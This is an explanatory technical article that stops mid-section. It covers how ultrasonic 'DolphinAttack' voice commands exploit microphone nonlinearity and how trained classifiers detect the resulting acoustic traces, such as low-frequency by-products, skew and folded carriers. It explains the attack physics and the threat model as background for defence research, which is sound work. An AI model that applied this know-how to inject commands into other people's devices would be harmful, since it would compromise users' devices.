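# Detecting ultrasonic voice attacks with trained classifiers: acoustic traces, training methods and limits

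## How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An ultrasonic voice attack sends a voice command at frequencies above the limit of human hearing, which is about 20 kHz (20,000 vibrations per second). The target's microphone turns the signal back into speech, so the device records what sounds like somebody talking while a person beside it hears nothing. The targets are phones, smart speakers, cars and other devices that act on spoken instructions. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) and *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this independently, and "DolphinAttack" has become a common name for the attack.

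One defence is a classifier, a program trained on example recordings to tell ordinary speech from demodulated audio, which is the speech-like recording the attack produces. A classifier needs no new hardware, so it suits devices already sold. It can work only if demodulated audio differs measurably from real speech, and the physics of the microphone gives good reason to expect this.

### Why the filter comes too late

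*Detecting Acoustic BackDoor Transmission of Inaudible Messages Using Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Kasher and colleagues, 2020) describes the fairly standard design of consumer microphones. Sound first moves a thin membrane called a diaphragm. Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS microphones (microelectromechanical systems, built at chip scale), in which the membrane and a fixed plate form a capacitor. When the membrane moves, the capacitance changes, producing a voltage on the order of tens of millivolts. A preamplifier multiplies this voltage by about ten. A low-pass filter then removes everything above a cutoff of roughly 20 to 24 kHz, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures what remains, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second.

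The filter comes just before the converter because the converter can represent only frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Without the filter, anything higher would be recorded as a false tone at a lower frequency. The ultrasound therefore passes through the diaphragm and the amplifier before it reaches the filter.

That order would do no harm if both stages were linear, meaning that the output was an exact scaled copy of the input. Ultrasound would keep its original frequencies, and the filter would remove it. But real components distort the signal slightly, which creates frequencies that were not in the input. Song and Mittal give the simplest case, in which two inaudible tones at 25 and 30 kHz produce a third at the difference between them, 5 kHz. The filter removes the original two tones but passes the third, because 5 kHz is within the range that microphones are designed to record.

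Accounts differ on which component is responsible. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues attribute the effect to the preamplifier, as do Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) in *MetaGuardian*. But Zhang and colleagues measured the signal as it left the microphone, before it reached the separate preamplifier. They played a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier to a MEMS microphone and an older electret type, and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both. Honzík and Novak (2024) describe a likely cause in *Reduction of Nonlinear Distortion in Condenser Microphones Using a Simple Post-Processing Technique*. Capacitance does not change in proportion to the gap between membrane and plate, so even a membrane that moves perfectly gives a slightly distorted voltage. Their model matched the main distortion of a MEMS microphone up to about 120 dB, but they tested it with audible sound, so the match is only indirect evidence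 about ultrasound. *MEMS Microphones as Ultrasonic Transducers* (2026) is more directly relevant. Its experiment with ultrasonic tones used a piezoelectric measuring microphone, which works without a capacitor, because a capacitor-based one might have added difference tones of its own.

If the capacitor itself distorts the signal, a filter placed before the amplifier would come too late to prevent it. Ning and colleagues note that such a filter is also hard to add, because most built-in microphones are closed chips with no accessible point to insert one.

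The existing filter's response also falls off gradually above the cutoff, so a strong carrier can reach the converter. In *MicGuard*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked several devices with a 32 kHz carrier and found a steady 16 kHz tone in some of the recordings, including those from an iPhone XR. Sampling at 48 kHz had folded the leaked carrier down to 48 − 32 = 16 kHz.

### The square law

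Engineers usually approximate the distortion with two terms. If $s$ is the incoming sound and $A$ and $B$ are constants of the microphone, then

$$\text{output} = A s + B s^2.$$

The first term is a faithful copy of the input, and the second is the distortion, where $B$ is small. Cubic and higher terms are generally weaker, and most authors drop them.

The attack signal uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. It starts from a carrier, a steady tone at some high frequency $f$, and varies the strength of that tone in step with the speech. Write $m$ for the speech wave, scaled to stay between −1 and 1:

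$$s = (1 + m)\cos(2\pi f t).$$

Suppose $m$ is a 2 kHz tone and the carrier is at 30 kHz. The sound in the air then contains only 28, 30 and 32 kHz components, so there is no 2 kHz sound to hear. The tone exists only as a rise and fall in the carrier's strength.

Now put $s$ through the microphone. The linear term gives $A(1+m)\cos(2\pi f t)$, which still sits around the carrier frequency, and the filter removes it. For the squared term, the identity $\cos^2 x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2x)$ gives

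$$B s^2 = \frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2 + \frac{B}{2}(1+m)^2\cos(4\pi f t).$$

The second part sits around twice the carrier frequency, so it goes as well. The first part no longer contains the carrier at all. Multiplied out, it is

$$\frac{B}{2}\left(1 + 2m + m^2\right),$$

and this is what reaches the converter. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (a different work from Song and Mittal's, despite the title), derive the same expression, and it was still in use in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025).

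The carrier swings equally far above and below zero, so it averages to zero over any short stretch. Once squared, it never goes below zero, and its average rises and falls with the carrier's strength, which the attacker has varied to follow the speech.

The 1 is a constant offset, which makes no sound. The $2m$ term is an undistorted copy of the intended command. The $m^2$ term is a by-product, the speech wave multiplied by itself. For a single tone at full modulation, the by-product is another constant plus a tone with twice the frequency and a quarter of the amplitude of the intended one. Halving the modulation reduces that fraction to an eighth, so lower modulation weakens the by-product relative to the command but doesn't eliminate it. Real speech contains many frequencies at once, and squaring it produces their sums and differences.

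The same square law adds a squared by-product to ordinary speech, but the large constant $A$ scales the speech and the small constant $B$ scales the by-product, so the by-product is negligible. In an attack, $B$ scales both the injected command and its by-product, so their ratio does not depend on $B$. Within this model, a more linear microphone therefore makes the command fainter, but the by-product remains just as strong relative to it. Speech recognisers tolerate the by-product well enough, since most of it lies weakly underneath the voice, but it is the first trace of an attack that a detector can hope to find.

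The model is only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet by ultrasound and found extra tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz, which at some carrier frequencies were stronger than the 400 Hz tone. A pure square law would not produce the 1,200 Hz tone. In the model of Honzík and Novak, $B$ is negative, which inverts the whole remainder. A listener would not notice the inversion, but it might affect a program that checks whether the waveform leans upward or downward.

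Squaring is also why these attacks have to be loud. Doubling the incoming sound pressure doubles the linear output but quadruples the demodulated speech. Doubling the distance to the speaker roughly halves the pressure, which cuts the speech to about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues measured their ultrasound at 125 dB at 10 cm from the speaker. *Non-intrusive MEMS microphone sensing of acoustic field state in resonant acoustic levitators* (2026), which is unrelated to voice attacks, reports strong distortion in microphones placed next to similarly intense ultrasound. Narrowing the hole in front of the microphone from 0.5 to 0.15 mm cut its total harmonic distortion from about 40% to 15%.

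### What DolphinAttack showed

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 16 device models running 7 speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. They tested separately whether a device would wake to its activation phrase and whether it would transcribe a command once awake. A trial counted as a success only if the device got every word right. The attack worked on nearly everything they tested, at distances ranging from 2 to 175 cm.

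| Device | Speech system | Longest range, command (cm) | Longest range, wake phrase (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 | 110 |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 | 165 |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 | 164 |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 | 12 |
| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 | 11 |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | none | 2 |

Siri ran on four of these seven devices, where the attack's results ranged from success at 175 cm to failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to audio hardware, and two iPhone SEs of identical specification behaved similarly. Measurements of bare microphones are consistent with that explanation. *Near-Ultrasonic Transfer Function and SNR of Differential MEMS Microphones Suitable for Photoacoustics* (Falkhofen and Wolff, 2023) reports tests of four MEMS models between 20 and 80 kHz. All four responded to ultrasound,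 but their sensitivity varied widely with frequency, and each had its own resonances, the lowest of which fell between 20 and 37 kHz. Two phones can therefore respond very differently to the same ultrasound, which will matter for any detector trained on only one of them.

The table is better read as a ranking of devices under one set-up than as a list of maximum ranges. Zhang and colleagues could command a Nexus 5X from at most 11 cm, but Song and Mittal, using different equipment, made one open its camera from 2 metres away. They also found that range grew steadily with the power fed to the speaker. Roy and colleagues later reached about 25 feet (7.6 metres) with an array of speakers.

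One smaller measurement bears directly on detection. Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" twice on the same phone, once played aloud and once delivered by ultrasound, and compared each recording with the original using a standard distance between the spectral shapes of two sounds. The audible version scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic one 7.6, where anything under 8 usually counts as good enough for speech recognition. So the demodulated word was intelligible to a machine, but only just inside the margin, and clearly further from the original than a normal recording. (They also ran a small detection test on the strength of such differences.)

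### The attacker and the defender

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do, also comes largely from Zhang and colleagues. The attacker wants the device to do something its owner has not asked for, such as placing a call to listen in, opening a malicious website or sending a false message. The attacker cannot touch the device, change its settings or install software on it, and cannot get the owner to do anything. The attacker can put or carry an ultrasonic speaker nearby, and can study another unit of the same model beforehand. The owner may be in the room but is not paying attention to the device.

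Some assistants respond only to their owner's voice. Roy and colleagues assume that an attacker can synthesise that voice, so voice matching offers no protection in their model. They also assume that the attacker is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows how the detector works and shapes the signal to evade it. Such an attacker is much harder to defend against than one who sends a command without trying to avoid detection. Delivery also varies. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent the ultrasound through solid surfaces instead of air.

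Two other threats to voice assistants are easy to confuse with ultrasonic attacks. An audible adversarial example is a sound, such as a song, altered so that the speech recogniser transcribes a command while listeners notice only music. It targets the recogniser's software, whereas an ultrasonic attack exploits a flaw in the microphone, and the recogniser correctly transcribes the speech it receives. A replay attack plays an audible recording of the owner through an ordinary loudspeaker, and a detector for it, such as *Void*, has to distinguish a loudspeaker from a living person. The microphone picks up the recording through the linear term, as it does normal sound, so the signal lacks the $m^2$ by-product of demodulation. A detector built for one of these threats may not catch the others.

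### What a detector has to work with

The surest evidence of an ultrasonic attack would be the ultrasound, but a detector usually doesn't receive it. The low-pass filter removes most of it, and speech systems then discard more. Apple describes the detector for the phrase "Hey Siri" as working from 16,000 samples per second. Amazon's *SpeechRecognizer 2.0* specification requires captured audio at the same rate, on a single channel, and Microsoft uses that rate as the default for speech recognition. A recording at this rate holds frequencies only up to 8 kHz, so it lacks both the carrier and the folded line at 16 kHz that reveals some attacks in 48 kHz recordings. A single channel also rules out comparing one microphone with another. Software on the device might get more complete audio, but a detector later in the processing chain has only the demodulated speech and must rely on acoustic traces,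 which are measurable features that ordinary recorded speech lacks or shows more weakly.

Most detectors look for those traces in a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues describe a typical method. One second of audio at 16 kHz is 16,000 numbers. A 20-millisecond window slides along it in 101 overlapping positions, and at each position a Fourier transform measures the energy in 40 frequency bands, spaced to follow human hearing (narrow at low frequencies, wide at high ones). Taking logarithms puts the energies on a decibel-like scale. The result is a 40-by-101 grid of 4,040 numbers, in which faint energy at frequencies below the voice can appear as a visible pattern.

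There are two main ways to train a classifier on such grids. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of real speech and attacks. A normal-only detector learns only from ordinary audio and flags whatever departs from it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Normality is Enough*, chose the second because attack patterns vary between devices, and nobody can collect examples from every device.

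### How to score a detector

Either kind of detector typically gives each recording a suspicion score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Two errors are possible. A false alarm is ordinary speech rejected as an attack, and a missed attack is an attack accepted as ordinary speech. (Much of the literature says "false rejection" and "false acceptance" instead.)

A detector might score five ordinary recordings at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, and five attacks at 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly rejects one ordinary recording (0.80) and misses one attack (0.40), so both error rates are 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches every attack but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.85 eliminates false alarms but misses three of the five attacks.

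Two summary measures can be calculated without choosing a threshold in advance. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the missed-attack rate, which is 20% in this example. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary recording. The example has 25 possible pairs of one attack and one ordinary recording, and the attack scores higher in 21, so the AUC is 0.84. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

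On 383,320 test samples from 24 devices, Li and colleagues report an average AUC of 99.48% and an equal error rate (EER) of 2.23%. At the equal-error threshold, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have a genuine command rejected about every two days, so a manufacturer might well choose a threshold that rejects fewer genuine commands but misses more attacks. Both figures also depend on the recordings as well as the detector. *Void*'s EER for replayed speech was 0.3% on one collection and 11.6% on another.

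## The traces an attack leaves in recorded audio

A detector's error rates depend on how much an attack changes the recording. Some changes come from the $m^2$ by-product, and others from the particular ultrasonic speaker and microphone. Each also has ordinary causes, such as a noisy fan, a window between the talker and the phone, or an old headset.

### Energy below 50 Hz

A voice has almost no energy below 50 Hz. Its lowest component, the fundamental, matches the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, roughly 100 times a second in men and 200 in women. The other components, called harmonics, lie at whole multiples of the fundamental. The loudness of speech rises and falls a few times a second as one syllable follows another, but this adds no energy at low frequencies. For example, a 200 Hz tone that swells and fades five times a second has energy at 195, 200 and 205 Hz, and none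 at 5 Hz.

Squaring creates some. Write the speech as $m = e\cos\varphi$, where $e$ is the envelope (the slowly changing strength of the sound) and $\cos\varphi$ is the rapid vibration. Then

$$m^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\cos 2\varphi.$$

The first part is half the squared envelope, a slow signal that rises and falls with the syllables. The second part vibrates at twice the original frequency. Real speech has many harmonics, and Roy and colleagues point out that each one adds to the low band that contains the first part.

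To see how large this is, take a 200 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.5 relative to full modulation, whose strength varies by 80% in either direction five times a second:

$$m = 0.5\,(1 + 0.8\cos 2\pi 5t)\cos 2\pi 200t.$$

The slow part of $m^2$ is then

$$0.125\,(1 + 0.8\cos 2\pi 5t)^2 = 0.165 + 0.2\cos 2\pi 5t + 0.04\cos 2\pi 10t.$$

The command arrives as $2m$, so the recorded tone has an average amplitude of 1. The by-product at 5 Hz therefore has 0.2 times the tone's amplitude, or about −14 dB, and the one at 10 Hz is at −28 dB.

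In recordings, Roy and colleagues found that power below 50 Hz rose with the loudness of an injected command but stayed nearly flat as real speech got louder. *Ultrasonic Attack Detection Employing Deep Learning*, an Intel patent by Trella, Lopatka and colleagues (2021), compared recordings of a single utterance in a woman's voice, played as ordinary sound and as an attack, with the overall levels matched. The attack recording had more energy below 50 Hz, and a simulated pair showed the same difference.

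Many ordinary sources also produce energy below 50 Hz. If the injected command is as loud in the recording as speech at 65 dB, a by-product 14 dB weaker corresponds to 51 dB, which ventilation or traffic can easily match. Roy and colleagues tried a detector that used only this energy but abandoned it because fans, air conditioners and wind caused false alarms, and a quiet attack left too little low-frequency energy to stand out.

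People talking close to a microphone also produce low-frequency bursts when the puff of air from a "p" or "b" strikes it. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) describes detectors that treat these pops as evidence of a live talker, because replaying a recording weakens them. So one kind of detector could take a burst of low-frequency energy as a sign that a command is genuine, while another could take it as a sign of an attack.

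### What survives a low-frequency filter

Voice assistants have little use for sound below 100 Hz, and phone makers have some freedom in how they treat it. Android's *5.4. Audio Recording* rules recommend that microphones for voice recognition have a response flat to within 3 dB from 100 to 4,000 Hz, but only within 20 dB of the middle range from 5 to 100 Hz. A phone at the lower limit would weaken the 5 Hz by-product from −14 to −34 dB.

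A deliberate high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, can do more damage. The gentlest standard type, with a cutoff at 100 Hz, reduces a 5 Hz signal by 26 dB and the 200 Hz tone by 1 dB, leaving the by-product 39 dB below the tone. The next steeper type leaves it 66 dB below. Under the sensitivity that Android's rules specify, a 65 dB tone should measure about 140 units in a 16-bit recording. The by-product would then measure about 1.6 units after the gentler filter and less than a tenth of a unit after the steeper one, where only long averaging might recover it.

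Some low-frequency processing is less destructive. The design of Trella and colleagues may remove a constant offset from the audio before classifying it. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the 5 Hz variation, but using a high-pass filter to remove the offset might. A filter weakens both the by-product and rumble from the room, so the ratio between them stays the same until noise from later stages masks both.

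The other half of $m^2$ passes through easily. In the example, it lies around 400 Hz, about 16 dB below the tone. A real voice with a 200 Hz fundamental also has a harmonic at 400 Hz, which is often stronger, so a detector can't easily separate the two.

### Low-frequency energy that follows the voice

The by-product rises and falls with somebody's words, unlike rumble from a fan, so Roy and colleagues measured how closely the low-frequency energy follows the voice. They split the recording at about 20 Hz, which they take as the typical width of a voice's harmonics. Above the split, they tracked the fundamental and calculated its power over time, which amounts to its squared envelope. They also calculated the total power below the split over time. After discarding the moments when the fundamental was weaker than average, they found that the correlation between the two series was consistently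 higher for attacks than for real speech.

Strictly, the square law predicts that the low-frequency *waveform* follows the squared envelope. Comparing the waveform's power instead gives a rougher match, but it doesn't depend on the sign of $B$.

Noise weakens this trace more gradually than it weakens a simple energy measurement. If the by-product follows the envelope perfectly in a silent room, their correlation is 1. Unrelated noise of equal power in the same band lowers the correlation to 0.71, and noise with ten times the power lowers it to 0.30, which is still above the value of about zero expected from real speech. But a short command contains only a few syllables, so chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.30. The trace is also absent when a voice is held at constant loudness, because its squared envelope doesn't vary.

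Overloading a microphone with ordinary speech is the most direct way to produce similar traces, since it causes much the same distortion. At normal levels the effect should be small. Android's tuning guidance for voice recognition requires total harmonic distortion below 1% for audible sound at 90 dB. If squaring caused all of that distortion, playing the example tone aloud to a microphone at the limit would produce a 5 Hz by-product at about −36 dB, 22 dB weaker than in the attack. Someone shouting directly into a phone could cause more distortion.

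### A lopsided waveform

The by-product $m^2$ is never negative, so it raises both the peaks and the troughs of the waveform. For a steady tone of amplitude 0.5, the sum $2m + m^2$ reaches 1.25 at the top and −0.75 at the bottom, a ratio of 1.67. Audio circuits usually block constant voltages, which removes the constant part of $m^2$ and changes the extremes to 1.125 and −0.875, a ratio of 1.29. Roy and colleagues call this amplitude skew. They measure it as the ratio of the largest positive to the largest negative amplitudes, averaging over the top 10% so that a single click doesn't distort the result.

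This trace can reverse or disappear. With the negative $B$ in Honzík and Novak's model, the waveform leans downward and the ratio becomes 0.78, so a detector that flags only ratios above 1 would miss it. Room reflections and filters also delay some frequencies more than others. If they shift the doubled tone by a quarter of its cycle relative to the original, the waveform no longer leans either way.

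Real voices also often have lopsided waveforms, because the vocal folds close more abruptly than they open. Radio stations use phase-shifting filters to even out their announcers' voices for this reason. Roy and colleagues expected real speech to be balanced, and this measure did separate real speech from attacks in their recordings, but they describe the margin as close.

### LipRead

Roy and colleagues built a detector called LipRead from these measurements. They first considered recovering the hidden command mathematically, by finding a signal $\hat v$ for which the recording equals $1 + 2\hat v + \hat v^2$, apart from a constant factor, and checking whether a speech recogniser transcribes $\hat v$ in the same way as the recording. They realised that it always would, because any such signal is a cleaner version of the same words, so the check cannot distinguish an attack from real speech.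 They also rejected two methods based on comparing several microphones or locating several speakers.

LipRead represents each recording as a point in three-dimensional space, using the power below 50 Hz, the correlation and the amplitude skew as coordinates. An ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) separates attacks from real speech. Roy and colleagues calculated the false-alarm and missed-attack rates for many candidate ellipsoids and chose the one with the lowest error at the point where the two rates were equal. They set this boundary using labelled recordings of attacks and real speech, so LipRead is a small supervised detector in the usual sense. They describe it as needing no training, by which they mean that nobody has to adjust it for each device or user.

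The evaluation used recordings of 5 hours of people speaking commands and 7 hours of attacks. The attacks used voices from 10 people on a 40 kHz carrier, played through an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers. Samsung S6 phones and off-the-shelf microphone chips recorded the audio. The results differ slightly between parts of the paper. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags.

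| Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, including altered signals | 97% | 98% |
| Attacks without alteration | 98% | 99% |
| Ordinary home with little interference | 99% | 99% |

Roy and colleagues also report an accuracy above 99% in all their experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. If the test data had the same 7-to-5 mix as the recorded hours, 97% precision and 98% recall would give an accuracy of about 97% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Under the same assumption, the false-alarm rate for the third row would be about 1.4%.

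In a separate test of background noise, 130 household sounds played at 50 to 80 dB while the voice stayed at 65 dB. Recall remained close to 100%, and precision fell slightly at the loudest levels, so noise caused a few more false alarms but hardly any missed attacks. Noise added to the attack signal to hide the traces also made little difference.

These are good results for three simple measurements, and they show that enough low-frequency energy survived in the recordings to be useful. But Roy and colleagues do not break the results down by device or say whether they tested the ellipsoid on different recordings from those they used to choose it. In *SUAD*, Liu and colleagues count LipRead among the detectors flexible enough to run on a smartphone, but note that such detectors cannot keep the injected signal out of the microphone.

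### Missing high frequencies

Trella and colleagues also found that, in their pair of recordings, the attack had less energy above 4 kHz than ordinary speech. They don't give a cause, but amplitude modulation may explain the difference.

Each frequency $g$ in the command travels as two ultrasonic components, one on either side of the carrier $f$. On a 40 kHz carrier, the 6 kHz part of an "s" sound travels at 34 and 46 kHz. The microphone recreates it by multiplying those components by the carrier. Let $H$ be the combined strength with which the ultrasonic speaker, the air and the microphone pass each frequency. If the two components arrive in step, the recovered strength is proportional to

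$$H(f)\,\frac{H(f-g) + H(f+g)}{2}.$$

If the equipment passes 34 and 46 kHz half as strongly as 40 kHz, the 6 kHz sound comes out at half its proper strength. Many ultrasonic speakers work well only near one frequency, which weakens the command's highest frequencies most. The simulation by Trella and colleagues included a filter that imitates the device's response, so the loss they saw in simulated attacks is consistent with this explanation.

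Sometimes the attacker never sends the high frequencies. In one experiment with a phone as the transmitter, Zhang and colleagues used a command with nothing above 3 kHz. Squaring such a command produces by-products up to 6 kHz, so anything the attack left between 3 and 6 kHz would be distortion.

Many harmless recordings also lack high frequencies. *Defending against Thru barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross Domain Sensing* (2023) reports that glass and wood weaken speech mainly above about 500 Hz, leaving a sound dominated by frequencies between 85 and 500 Hz. The paper considers using the missing high frequencies to detect speech from behind a barrier, but judges the method unreliable because speech sounds themselves differ in their high-frequency content. An "s" has a lot of energy above 4 kHz, while most vowels have little. Older Bluetooth headsets sample speech 8,000 times a second,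 so their recordings contain nothing above 4 kHz.

### Differences between 500 and 1,000 Hz

Zhang and colleagues proposed a trace in the middle of the voice band. They recorded a phrase from Google's speech synthesiser twice, once played aloud and once delivered on a 25 kHz carrier, and compared both recordings with the original. The ultrasonic version differed visibly from the other two between 500 and 1,000 Hz.

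They do not explain why the difference falls there. Squaring doubles frequencies, so strong speech energy between 250 and 500 Hz would create by-products in this range, but an uneven response to ultrasound could have a similar effect. The distortion also depends on the carrier frequency. On the Nexus 7, it outweighed the intended tone when the carrier was below 23 kHz. Speech recognition failed under those conditions, so successful attacks tend to have weaker distortion.

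Ordinary speech can leave a similar trace. Vowels differ partly in how much energy they have between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and rooms and loudspeakers alter that energy further. A detector in a phone can't compare the recording with the original phrase, as Zhang and colleagues could.

Their classifier used 15 features calculated from each recording, not just this band. It was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of examples. Twelve synthetic voices said "Hey Siri", and each provided one ordinary recording and one attack. After training on 10 of these 24 recordings, the classifier labelled the other 14 correctly. With only seven attacks in the test, a detector that missed a third of attacks would still have a 6% chance of catching all seven. The result shows that the two kinds of recording differed in this set-up, but not which of the 15 features separated them.

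### A carrier folded into the recording

A leaked carrier is the most distinctive trace, when there is one. In *MicGuard*, Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for where folding puts it. A tone at $f$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, appears at

$$f_a = |f - k f_s|,$$

where $k$ is the whole number that brings the result below half the sampling rate. With 48 kHz sampling and $k = 1$, it gives the 16 kHz tone that a 32 kHz carrier left on some devices. On a spectrogram, such a tone is a straight horizontal line that lasts for the whole attack.

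Liu and colleagues had ultrasonic speakers for 25, 32 and 40 kHz. The formula gives these positions for each, at the two usual sampling rates:

| Carrier (kHz) | Line with 48 kHz sampling (kHz) | Line with 44.1 kHz sampling (kHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 19.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 12.1 |
| 40 | 8 | 4.1 |

The 16 kHz line disappears from the spectrogram when a device reduces the sampling rate to 16 kHz for a speech recogniser. A properly designed device first filters out everything above 8 kHz, including the line. Android's recording rules require such a filter on devices that offer high-quality raw capture. Without the filter, a program that reduced 48 kHz audio to 16 kHz by keeping every third sample would fold the line again, to $|16 - 16| = 0$, and turn it into a constant offset.

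The one exception in the table is a 40 kHz carrier sampled at 44.1 kHz, which would appear at 4.1 kHz, inside the speech band, and would remain after the reduction to 16 kHz. This can happen only if enough of the carrier gets past the first filter, which usually blocks 40 kHz more strongly than 32 kHz.

*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) considers attacks with lower carriers, between 17 and 22 kHz. These are below half of a 48 kHz sampling rate, so they would not fold. If the filter let them through, they would appear at their true frequencies, and downsampling to 16 kHz would remove them.

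Whether a line appears depends on the carrier's power and the device's filter. Liu and colleagues saw one in recordings from the iPhone XR and two dedicated recorders, but not in those from an iPhone 6s. Dedicated recorders tend to have more permissive filters.

Their program finds the line by comparing each row of the spectrogram with a constant row, picking the closest match and checking that its energy stays level over time. Their test recordings have a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which is too low to capture a 16 kHz line, yet they report that the check slightly improved accuracy and cut processing time by about 40%. They do not explain how the check found lines in those recordings, but it may have run before they reduced the sampling rate.

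Steady tones can also come from sources other than an attack. An old tube television emits a tone just under 16 kHz, close to where a folded 32 kHz carrier appears. An ultrasonic pest repeller can leave a real folded line even though it carries no voice command. Liu and colleagues suggest letting users keep a rejected recording, or switch the check off when they record single tones on purpose.

### Disordered spectra

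Because carrier lines are unreliable, Liu and colleagues looked for a trace that every device would show. They argue that a microphone's circuits, designed for audible sound, respond to anything outside that range with a mixture of harmonics, interference and noise. The energy in the recording should therefore be less orderly than in normal speech.

They first measured this with sample entropy, which is higher when similar stretches of a signal are less likely to continue in similar ways. It averaged 0.08 in ordinary recordings and between 0.36 and 0.61 in recordings from ultrasonic, laser and electromagnetic attacks.

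A single entropy value for a whole recording doesn't show where the disorder occurs, so MicGuard calculates entropy separately for small patches of the spectrogram. The entropy of a 16-cell patch ranges from 0 bits, when all the energy is in one cell, to 4 bits, when the energy is spread evenly. The clear harmonics of voiced speech keep the values low, while diffuse noise raises them. MicGuard's normal-only model takes the resulting map of entropy values as input.

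The researchers compared three versions of entropy and chose the one that placed ordinary and injected audio farthest apart on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. This is weak evidence for the choice, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups. Better evidence is that the full system reached 99.4% accuracy with the entropy map but only 76.2% with an ordinary spectrogram of sound strength.

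Background noise is also disordered. When Liu and colleagues raised white noise from 50 to 70 dB, the average AUC fell from 98.6% to 96.8%, and with background speech it fell from 97.7% to 95.9%. They attribute the decline partly to false alarms on ordinary speech, because the noise resembles the disorder that the system treats as a sign of an attack. Distance may have a similar effect. A voice from across the room is faint relative to the noise, as demodulated speech often is, and entropy alone cannot distinguish the two.

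### Which traces are unavoidable?

The traces of $m^2$ are the most likely to generalize across attacks, because the square law produces this by-product in any microphone. Dividing the signal among several speakers does not prevent it, since the microphone squares the combined sound. But the derivation also assumes plain amplitude modulation. A signal with a different shape can leave a different by-product, so the square law alone does not guarantee the 5 Hz component at −14 dB. Roy and colleagues tried to model the correlation mathematically but could not describe the variety of voices and real-world noise well enough. They present LipRead without a formal guarantee, and only for voice commands.

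Even an unavoidable by-product of an attack helps detection only if the device records it. If a phone has a steep low-frequency filter, its recording could contain almost none of the distortion that theory predicts below 50 Hz, even when the attack produces it.

The evidence for the other traces depends more on the equipment used. The loss above 4 kHz depends on the ultrasonic speaker and microphone, and Trella and colleagues illustrate it with one utterance. The difference at 500–1,000 Hz comes from one synthetic phrase on one carrier. The folded line requires a strong carrier, a permissive filter and a high sampling rate. Disorder appeared across a wider range of devices and in three kinds of attack, which suggests a more general effect, but it may partly reflect a low speech-to-noise ratio. The variation between devices that led Li and colleagues to train only on ordinary audio could come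 from squaring, equipment or both.

If every attack in a training set uses the same ultrasonic speaker, carrier frequency and phone, the by-product of squaring and the quirks of that speaker may distinguish attacks from other recordings equally well, so a classifier could learn either.

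## Training a neural network on spectrograms

LipRead uses three measurements chosen by hand, based on the physics. A neural network instead takes in the whole spectrogram, and training determines which parts it uses. The network can therefore detect traces that nobody thought to measure.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Method of defending against inaudible attacks on voice assistant*, rely more on hand-designed features than LipRead does. They calculate 11 numbers from each command, including its average level, its skewness (how lopsided the values are) and its spectral centroid (the average frequency, weighted by energy). They scale each number so that its maximum is 1, then train a support vector machine. Their iPhone SE examples are based on 100 sentences by 10 speakers, and the attack versions are real recordings of attacks with carriers between 20 and 45 kHz.

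Xu and colleagues found that demodulated commands were weak at high frequencies regardless of the phone, command or speaker. This supports the observation by Trella and colleagues, based on a single utterance, of a loss above 4 kHz. But the distortion varied so much between device types that Xu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each, so a defender must record attacks on every device model that needs protection.

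An Intel design, which Trella and colleagues filed as a patent in December 2018, feeds spectrograms to a neural network instead of using hand-picked features. It simulates the attacks for training, which avoids the recording sessions.

### Cutting out the wake word

A voice assistant continuously runs a small keyword detector to detect a wake word such as "Alexa". In the Intel design, the microphone audio goes to both the keyword detector and the attack detector. When the keyword detector finds the wake word, it passes the word's location in the audio to the attack detector, which cuts out that stretch, computes its spectrogram and classifies it. If the result is "attack", the device cancels the wake-up and does not act on a command. An optional earlier stage can boost the signal, combine several microphones to favour sound from one direction, and cancel the sound of the device's own loudspeaker.

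Checking only the wake word makes the classifier's job easier, because every example contains the same speech sounds. "Alexa" always contains an "s", for example, so missing energy above 4 kHz is more suspicious there than in speech generally. (Amazon's alternative wake word, "Echo", has no such sound.)

The drawback is that once the owner has said the wake word, the detector does not check what the microphone picks up next. Xu and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole command. They divide the audio into 20-millisecond segments and mark the start of the command where four segments in a row exceed an energy threshold, and the end where four in a row fall below it. They send the command to the speech recogniser only if the classifier accepts it. The device therefore cannot act until the command has ended.

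### The network, layer by layer

The network processes the spectrogram one column, or frame, at a time. The patent gives no window length. With 16 kHz audio and a 20-millisecond window, each frame would hold 161 numbers, for frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 50 Hz. The network would then have about 157,000 adjustable weights, which is small by current standards:

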